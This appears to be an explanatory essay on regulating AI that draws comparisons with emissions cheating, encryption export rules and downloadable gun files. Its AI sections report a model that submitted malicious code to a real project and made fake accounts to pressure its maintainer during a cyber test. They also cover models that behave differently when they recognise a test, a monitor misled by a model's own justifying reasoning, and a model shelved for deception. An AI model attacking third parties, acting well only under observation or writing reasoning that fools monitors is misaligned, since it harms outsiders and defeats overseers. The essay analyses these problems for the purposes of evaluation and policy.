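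AI safety measures also differ in whether better engineering can recover the lost performance. The accuracy that a reasoning model loses in crude safety training is like the fuel that cars wasted before 1975. Researchers have recovered much of it by rewriting the training examples, and a rule that imposed this loss on everyone might reduce accuracy only slightly within a few years. A system that only predicts is more like a truck with a speed limiter. Its design rules out actions that many jobs require, and better training does not change this. It also falls further behind as agents improve, while the truck's loss stays at 10 or 15%.

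In other respects, trucks and cars are easier to regulate than AI models. Officials can measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, although carmakers have found ways to cheat. A truck's speed limit is a setting in its engine computer that an inspector can read. A mechanic can change it, but only on one truck at a time. Military vehicles lost little performance because the government can exempt them.

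The comparison between car rules and AI rules depends most on whether buyers can avoid a rule by going across a border. California has long had stricter emission limits than the rest of the country. *Fuel Economy Trends in Passenger Car Fleets* (1979), which analysed the records of 20,728 cars, found that those built to the state's standards got fewer miles per gallon than those built to the national ones. Californians could not simply buy the more efficient version in Nevada, because the state can identify a car's certification from its serial number when the owner registers it. People don't register the AI models they download, so there is no equivalent check.

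## Diesel emissions cheating and the limits of inspection

The emission controls of the 1970s made cars noticeably worse, and some owners disconnected them. Diesel engines later tempted both owners and a manufacturer to bypass emission controls. Volkswagen programmed cars to run the controls fully only during official tests, and owners disabled them on more than half a million American pickup trucks.

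### Why Volkswagen cheated

A diesel engine burns its fuel at high pressure with a large surplus of air. It gets more work out of each gallon than a gasoline engine, but these conditions also form nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help create smog. The three-way converter in gasoline cars can't remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust because the exhaust contains too much oxygen.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes two other devices that Volkswagen used. Its older models had an adsorber, a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides and needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it. Some newer models injected a urea solution into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The urea tank takes up space and needs refilling. With either device, removing more of the pollution uses more fuel or more fluid.

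Volkswagen marketed its diesel cars to Americans on their fuel economy. When it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had concluded they could not build a diesel that would both meet the stricter American emissions limits and sell well enough. It had also restricted urea flow so that a tank would last until the routine service at about 10,000 miles. A car that met the limits would have cost more to build or run, or needed more attention from its owner.

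In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds without being steered. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls in full during the test and cut them back the rest of the time. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

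### How road measurements exposed the software

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the roads could not account for the Volkswagen results.

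When road measurements raised suspicions about its diesel emissions, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's tests showed that emissions were still too high. The company admitted that it had cheated in September 2015, only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

The first violation notice covered about 482,000 American cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). Regulators later added larger Audi, Porsche and Volkswagen models, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million cars. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams a mile. A car emitting 40 times that limit, the top of the range, would produce about 72 pounds of excess nitrogen oxides over 12,000 miles a year. At that mileage,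 the 482,000 cars would together emit at most about 17,000 excess tons a year.

Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA soon told manufacturers it would add extra tests for defeat devices to its checks. An EPA official refused to tell carmakers what the new tests would be. The European Union had been developing a road test for years and made it compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Cars could initially emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, because traffic, weather and portable instruments all add variation. Regulators accepted this loss of precision to get a test that was much harder to anticipate.

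The fraud had covered seven model years before anyone announced it, although portable emissions instruments already existed. A car's exhaust can be inspected in principle, but somebody has to measure it in the right conditions.

### Owners who removed the controls

EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners had disabled the emissions controls on 557,478 trucks, based on evidence from about five years of enforcement investigations into companies that sold defeat devices to truck owners. CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020) gives the same figure. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) describes the estimate as apparently the first of its kind in any country.

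The estimate covers only pickups rated at 8,500 to 14,000 pounds that owners altered after 2009 and before 2020. It leaves out lighter diesel pickups and is based on sales that investigators knew about, so the true number of tampered trucks is probably higher. Even so, the estimate amounts to about 15% of diesel trucks nationwide, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Updates Enforcement Policy for Tampering and Defeat Devices*.

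The National Law Review reports estimated pollution of more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides, or roughly one ton per truck, and 5,000 tons of particulates. A Volkswagen emitting at the top of its range would take about 28 years to produce as much excess nitrogen oxides as one of these trucks. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* equates the effect on air quality to adding more than 9 million legal pickups to the roads, so each altered truck polluted about as much as 17 legal ones.

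Owners typically removed the emissions controls when a truck was about three years old, because by then they worried less about the warranty and the truck still had tens or hundreds of thousands of miles left in it. The controls use fuel and fluid and sometimes need expensive repairs, so removing them could save an owner money every day. A coal plant owner who switched off the scrubber would save money too, but the monitor in the chimney would report it within the hour. Pickups don't send such reports, and many states don't test diesel exhaust at all.

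In the Volkswagen case, regulators dealt with one company, which could recall its cars or buy them back. No single company was behind the tampering by diesel pickup owners, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*, so the EPA pursued the sellers. It found numerous businesses making and selling hardware and software for the purpose. Sellers can copy the software for almost nothing, but someone still has to alter each truck, whereas an altered AI model can be copied without repeating the alteration.

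The EPA made defeat devices an enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. Manufacturers and dealers faced civil penalties of up to $48,192 for each act of tampering. *EPA Doubles Down on Prohibition of Emissions Defeat Devices* (Doyle, 2021) describes a Pennsylvania hauling business that paid $2 million in a case involving about 30 heavy trucks, while a related company paid $2.3 million. Prosecutors charged six people, and one went to prison for six months.

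The federal government has since eased both the rules and their enforcement. Diesel trucks that use urea are built to lose power, or "derate", when the tank runs dry or the system develops a fault. This was meant to make owners maintain the emission controls, but an owner whose truck slows to a crawl because of a faulty sensor also has a reason to remove them. In August 2025 the EPA urged manufacturers to reprogram existing vehicles. Under its guidance, a heavy truck gets a warning for 650 miles or 10 hours, then a mild loss of power, and a 25 mph limit only after about 4,200 miles or two working weeks. The agency also said that new diesel trucks from the 2027 model year must avoid sudden, severe power loss when the urea runs out.

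In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, though civil penalties remain available. This probably makes owners more willing to remove emissions controls, because doing so is less risky. The change to gentler derating probably has the opposite effect, because legal controls now reduce performance less.

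As with the rules of the 1970s, military value played little part in either episode.

### What outsiders can learn about an AI model

American carmakers run the official emission tests on their own cars, and the EPA repeats some of them. AI developers also test their own models, but outside checks depend much more on the developer's cooperation. The West Virginia researchers needed only the cars, while a researcher who rents access to a released AI model can study its answers but not its training process, the models the company uses only internally, or the records of what those models did.

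Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

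This is like approving a car because its engine is too small to pollute much. The approval may be correct, but it no longer holds once the car has a bigger engine.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

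METR got far more access for its next assessment, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

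Readers have to trust METR's judgement on these points. Volkswagen's engine software was also a trade secret, but California could check the university's readings by measuring the cars' exhaust.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The test had real internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*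 (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would behave in the same way. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and an opportunity to attack an unrelated third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
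|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much safer, but their written reasoning also mentioned far more often that the exercise might be a test of their alignment. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this.

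Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody can be hurt may attack more readily than it would on a real network, so its 32% attack rate could be too high. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but that result can mislead too. When it held back, it mainly said the attack would be impractical, so it might attack where doing so is easier.

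A model that behaves well only when it detects a test misleads inspectors much as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to cheat, but nobody has shown that a developer trained a model to do so. The cause is also harder to find in a model. Investigators could look for the defeat device in the engine's code, while a model's tendency to detect tests is spread across billions of weights and may be a by-product of ordinary training.

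A model's answers about whether an action is harmful don't reliably show whether it will take that action. The institute replayed the July incident in simulation and added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task instead of being asked about it, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 such edits. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would do harm.

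### OpenAI's own tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's internal tests can still stop a product. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

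Volkswagen's supervisors faced a comparable choice between a delay and a product that broke emissions limits, and they chose to hide the problem. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that some developers will accept a deployment delay without an inspector forcing them to. It is weaker evidence about the models that pass, because the tests that caught Astra could miss a model that recognised them. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because they don't have the shelved model.

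### What corresponds to a road test

The closest equivalent to a road test is a method OpenAI introduced in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues observe that most safety tests are unrepresentative and recognisable as tests. They instead take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count how often it misbehaves. Because the prompts came from real users, they give the model few clues that anyone is testing it.

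The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers' method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. If it predicts a fault in one message in 10,000, the true rate has an even chance of lying between about one in 15,000 and one in 6,700.

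The method in the same source uses a sample of about 1.3 million conversations and cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a model did something dangerous once in 10 million messages, the sample would have only about a 12% chance of containing at least one case, assuming one reply per conversation. A service that handled a billion messages a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Emissions inspectors don't face this problem, because a badly controlled engine pollutes on almost every trip.

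OpenAI holds the old conversations, so an outside inspector cannot run this test without the company's help. The method also works best for things people already do with AI, and provides little evidence about uses that begin only when a more capable model appears.

The most dangerous AI behaviour cannot be tested under real conditions. Driving a dirty diesel for a few hours does negligible damage, but putting a hacking agent on the open internet to see whom it attacks would endanger people. Something like this happened by accident in July, and the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. It has to use simulations, which a capable model may recognise, and its researchers are trying to make them more realistic.

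The portable instrument in the back of a Volkswagen also measured the pollution itself, whereas no instrument can directly measure a model's intentions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only better at the benchmarks. Cotra worries that plans for auditing AI companies are advancing faster than the science an auditor would need.

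Inspectors get closest by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Järviniemi and colleagues could not have understood the July incident without it. But in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning offered a justification for it. The model under inspection writes that reasoning, so relying on it is like taking an emissions reading from Volkswagen's own software.

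## Export-grade encryption, software weakened by government rule

In the 1990s, American software companies weakened their own products to comply with the law. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so companies sold foreign customers versions that were easier to break. They did this openly, whereas Volkswagen's engineers secretly weakened a control that the law required. People can copy encryption software and send it abroad, much as they can with the weights of an open AI model.

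Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, almost no one but governments and armies had good methods. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how that changed after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to communicate securely. By the 1990s, businesses needed encryption to take payments over the internet. American intelligence agencies, which collect foreign communications, stood to lose access to the messages of anyone who adopted it.

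The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of encryption policy, identifies two purposes behind the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to see and influence what companies were developing. A company that applied for an export licence had to show officials its product.

### Why a 40-bit key is weak

A key is a number whose length is measured in binary digits, or bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, and 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Someone who intercepts a message and knows the encryption method can try one key after another until the text makes sense. On average, this takes half the possible keys.

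The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 830,000 keys a second, the speed of a computer that an MIT student used in January 1996.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A billion such computers, each a billion times as fast, would still need about 13 million years to try every 128-bit key. With RC4, the encryption method in Netscape's web browser, a long key takes about as much computing as a short one. The 40-bit limit therefore saved nobody any money, and it kept companies from supplying stronger encryption at almost no extra cost.

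### How the export rule worked

Until 1983, every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department, which kept such products on the US Munitions List. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used RC4 or a related method with 40-bit keys and did not let users substitute stronger encryption. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

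Officials could check the encryption easily. The State Department sent a company test data and a key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and the product qualified automatically if the result was correct. No comparable test can show what an AI model can do.

American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys but limited the download version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too, and far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it, but many would not. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad. A second version of a product was fairly cheap to write but expensive to market, support and maintain, so many companies sold everyone the weaker one.

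### How the limit lost its force

In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke a 40-bit Netscape session that someone had posted as a public challenge. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines, and found the key in eight days after trying just over half the possibilities. Five months later, an MIT student broke a 40-bit session in about the same time with one $83,000 computer. Its maker, Integrated Computing Engines (1996), put the cost at $584 a session, while Netscape had said at least $10,000. Integrated Computing Engines was advertising its machine, but the speed is plausible, since 830,000 keys a second for eight days covers 52% of the possible keys, and a search has to cover half of them on average.

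The intelligence agencies presumably wanted to be able to break 40-bit keys, but the demonstrations showed that a student could break them too, and faster computers would keep making it easier.

Foreign companies could also sell encryption without the American limit. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. The National Research Council looked at some of the foreign products and found serious flaws, such as a British one that accepted a single-character key. A January 1996 government study had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. But the foreign industry was growing. A June 1999 George Washington University report, cited by Kehl and colleagues, found that more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products, and that these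 were similar in average quality to American ones.

Some strong American encryption spread abroad without being sold. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and people abroad got copies even though Zimmermann had said nobody should use it outside the United States. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges. By then PGP was one of the most widely used systems for secure email.

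The government also treated printed code differently from the same code on disk. Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* contained source code, the human-readable text of a program, for working encryption software. American buyers also got a floppy disk with the same code. When an engineer, Philip Karn, asked whether the two could be exported, the State Department allowed the book but not the disk. Critics objected that terrorists could simply type in the code from the book. Having to type it was a weak barrier, but the National Research Council explained that it added a step at which an adversary could make mistakes, and that the government was relying on several partial barriers.

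### Bernstein and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions for programming a computer to use it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three, although it later exempted the paper. He sued in February 1995. A federal judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment, and then found the export rules unconstitutional.

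The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court reasoned in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that programmers write source code for people to read and can use it to express ideas. It objected to the licensing process because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, an application had no deadline once it reached the president, and no court could review a refusal. The ruling therefore didn't settle whether a better-designed rule could restrict code.

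According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, the case went back to Judge Patel, and she ruled in 2003 that Bernstein had no standing to sue. Karn had lost a similar suit in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the outcome of such cases generally depended on whether a court saw the software as mainly expressive or mainly functional. The same question came up again with downloadable gun files.

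Bernstein's argument that source code is protected speech, which briefly won in court, fits AI models less well, because people can read ideas in source code but not in a list of billions of weights.

### Lost sales and the end of the controls

Industry groups estimated large losses for American companies. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, and the Business Software Alliance said that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

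Nobody could verify these figures. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. If a foreign buyer never asks an American company for a bid, nobody records a lost sale. When encryption is one feature of a larger program, it is unclear whether to count the value of the feature or the whole program. The estimates are poor evidence of how much the companies lost, but Congress took the complaints seriously. A bill to remove most of the controls eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority.

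The government first tried to keep its access without limiting the strength of encryption. It proposed "key escrow", in which a third party would hold a spare key that the authorities could obtain, and offered looser export rules to companies that agreed. Most of the industry and many security experts rejected the idea, partly because a store of spare keys creates a new target for thieves. The controls then ended in stages.

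| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 1996 | Americans may take encryption products abroad temporarily for personal use without a licence |
| November 1996 | Most commercial encryption moves from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but many products still need a licence |
| September 1998 | The government announces that products with 56-bit keys will no longer need a licence |
| September 1999 | The White House announces the end of nearly all limits on retail products, whatever their key length |
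| January 2000 | New rules allow exports of any strength to individuals, companies and other non-government users in most countries |

Netscape then offered its 128-bit browser abroad in 23 languages, InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reports.

### Weakened software that outlived the rule

In 2015 researchers disclosed two related flaws, called FREAK and Logjam, in the software that protects web traffic. The export rules had limited the keys that a browser and server could use to agree on a shared secret, often to 512 bits. These keys rely on different mathematics from RC4's, so a 512-bit key of this kind is far weaker than a 128-bit RC4 key. Fifteen years after the rules ended, many servers still accepted the short keys. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could force both sides to use them, and computers could by then break a 512-bit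 key in hours.

FREAK affected traffic between Apple or Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws on the decision to split encryption into domestic and export grades. Vermeer adds that export-grade encryption contributed to weaknesses revealed in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. Unlike the cars of 1973, which eventually wore out, obsolete software settings can remain in use until someone removes them.

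### What the controls achieved

Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually reduce their access, so delay was a realistic aim. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies accounted for more than half of global information technology sales, and very few foreign companies offered encryption inside ordinary software. Programs such as PGP were available but less convenient than built-in encryption, so fewer people used them. A few copies of a good encryption program posed little threat to intelligence collection, but 20 million copies might, which helps explain the investigation of Zimmermann.

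It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any strength, so the delay was partly because most people did not care much about security. Major powers developed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used methods that were practically unbreakable.

Vermeer similarly judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, probably the ones who worried the intelligence agencies most, could still get it. The government had some success around 1979, when the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with universities on limited security reviews of research. That agreement broke down as commercial demand grew and companies felt excluded from decisions.

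Partial success was useful for intelligence because agencies could learn a great deal from the many people who did not bother with encryption. It would be less useful against dangerous AI because one determined group with a strong hacking model can do serious harm even if everyone else uses a weaker one.

The encryption rule also served military interests, because weak products abroad helped American intelligence while the government could keep using strong encryption itself. The rule still collapsed, despite objections from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. An AI safety rule that weakened the army's own systems would start without that support.

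Bernstein could write a cipher as a student, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of scarce, specialised chips, which officials can count and stop at a border. The United States already restricts their export. Vermeer warns that such controls may fail if people can eventually build dangerous models with general-purpose hardware. Export controls also do little about weights that a developer has already published, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

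## Downloadable gun files and 3D printers

In May 2013 the State Department applied its arms-export rules, which had once covered encryption software, to a group that was giving away gun designs online. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design in thin layers of plastic or another material. With a printer and the right file, someone can make gun parts at home without a serial number or a background check. Guns made this way are called ghost guns, as are guns assembled from kits of unfinished parts.

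Officials first tried to control who could publish the files, then who could receive them, and most recently what a printer can print.

### A letter that came after the downloads

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to guns, began posting its files in 2012. They included the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. According to *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, the State Department argued that the files were potentially technical data about weapons on the US Munitions List, that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, and that exporters needed approval in advance. Violations could bring fines of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. Defense Distributed took the files down.

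By then people had downloaded the gun files hundreds of thousands of times, according to Judge Jones, who dissented from the ruling. Other websites kept offering copies. The letter stopped the original publisher from releasing more designs but did not remove the copies already in circulation.

The department was also slow to answer when Defense Distributed asked which files the rules covered, taking nearly two years when it was supposed to respond within 45 days. Jones added that in almost 40 years of munitions controls the department had never before acted against anyone for posting files on the internet.

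Defense Distributed sued and asked for an injunction that would let it publish while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit refused, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the refusal was a mistake, the group would lose its right to publish for a few years, whereas files posted under a mistaken injunction would stay online "essentially forever". Jones, who dissented, thought the danger slight because many of the files were already easy to find. The majority replied that the group planned to publish many more.

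A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces the same imbalance, since it can always publish them later but cannot undo a release.

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the files counted as speech. It noted that publishing them only to Americans would have been lawful, because the rules covered exports. Defense Distributed also sold a desktop milling machine that could make gun parts, but the State Department restricted exports of only the files, not the machine.

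### The government changes its mind

In April 2018 the government was still arguing that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security, but it settled later that month. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019) describes the State Department as abandoning its earlier positions. The department agreed to remove certain gun files from the Munitions List, to allow their release while it wrote the new rule, and to give Defense Distributed a letter approving unlimited distribution. The public learned of the settlement on 10 July, one day after the deadline for commenting on the proposed rule.

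Eight states and the District of Columbia sued. In 2019, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found the change arbitrary, partly because the State Department had not addressed its own finding that publishing such files would threaten national security (recounted in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State*, 2020).

The government tried again in January 2020. New rules moved most ordinary firearms, along with the files for making them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one. Commerce does not normally control published information, but it made an exception for gun files posted online in a form "ready for insertion" in a printer. Seventeen states objected that the exception was too narrow. It seemed to leave out files in other formats and files shared by other means, and the states had evidence that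 those were almost as easy to use.

The court in Washington blocked the transfer of gun files to Commerce in March 2020, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the block the following year. The transfer took place on 26 May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown, repeats the states' warning that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. That is too strong for files a printer can read directly, which Commerce still controls, but it may be about right for the rest.

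The files' military value gave the government little reason to keep the stricter controls. The State Department justified the transfer by saying the files provided no critical military or intelligence advantage. Intelligence agencies had fought to keep foreign encryption weak, but no agency had a comparable stake in gun files.

### New Jersey's law on distribution

After the federal government withdrew, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed in July 2018 to stop publishing printable gun files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

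That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part. Very few people hold that licence. The law also made it a crime to print a gun without it.

Defense Distributed has published gun files on its website again since 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses unlicensed people in New Jersey and anyone outside the United States. The law therefore changed the behaviour of the best-known publisher. The law has much less power over foreign websites that host the same files and screen nobody.

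### Functional and expressive code

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that New Jersey was punishing speech. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for several years about which of them should hear the case. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled on 12 February 2026. Its decision, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, is now the fullest court ruling on when the First Amendment applies to computer code.

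The ruling depends on the difference between First Amendment coverage and protection. A court asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict an activity only if the amendment covers that activity. Even then the government may win, so a covered activity isn't always protected.

In Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, a court had held that the First Amendment covered source code, but the opinion was later withdrawn. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further in a similar case and treated all source code as covered. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

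Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, rejected the comparison. A score has no purely practical use, whereas code can carry out a task simply because somebody wrote it. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of kicking someone in the shins. Nobody has a constitutional right to do it. On this view, code that only performs a function falls outside the First Amendment, and code that somebody uses to express ideas falls inside it. To tell which is which, a court should look at five factors:

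- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code, the version meant for computers
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- the purpose or purposes for which it operates
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court never applied the factors to the gun files. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that the files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain how they worked or what ideas they conveyed. A lower court had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add that explanation, and they declined. The ruling therefore leaves open whether New Jersey may ban the files. It establishes only that a publisher has to show expression before a court will examine the ban under the First Amendment.

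Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets this as improving technology companies' chances of protection, provided judges find their code expressive enough. Most of the factors suggest that a model's weights are functional, since people can't read the numbers and mostly download them to run the model. A developer could reply that researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, which would count as evidence under a test that depends on use. The Sixth Circuit's broader rule might not help the developer, since it concerned source code that programmers read.

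### The Supreme Court petition

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and that August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), first ask the justices to settle which court should have heard the case. They then argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. They want courts to treat code as they treat threats and incitement, which also have harmful practical effects, by starting from the position that it is speech and then asking when the government may punish it.

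The lawyers also argue that the files do nothing by themselves, because a person has to add software, equipment and judgement to make anything. But the New Jersey law covers only files that can program a printer to make a gun.

A ruling that gun files are speech would not necessarily make them legal to share. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that code could be speech but still upheld a ban on software for unlocking DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the software did.

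Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal court in Florida used the ruling's five-factor test to deny temporary relief in a challenge to California's restrictions on gun-making code.

New Jersey at first told the U.S. Supreme Court that it would not respond to the petition. The justices asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of 2 December, the docket showed no later entry, so it was unclear whether the Court would hear the case.

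### From the file to the printer

People can copy a gun file for free, but someone has to manufacture and sell every printer. In May 2026 New York became the first state to enact a law aimed at the printers. California's legislature was considering a similar bill, AB 2047.

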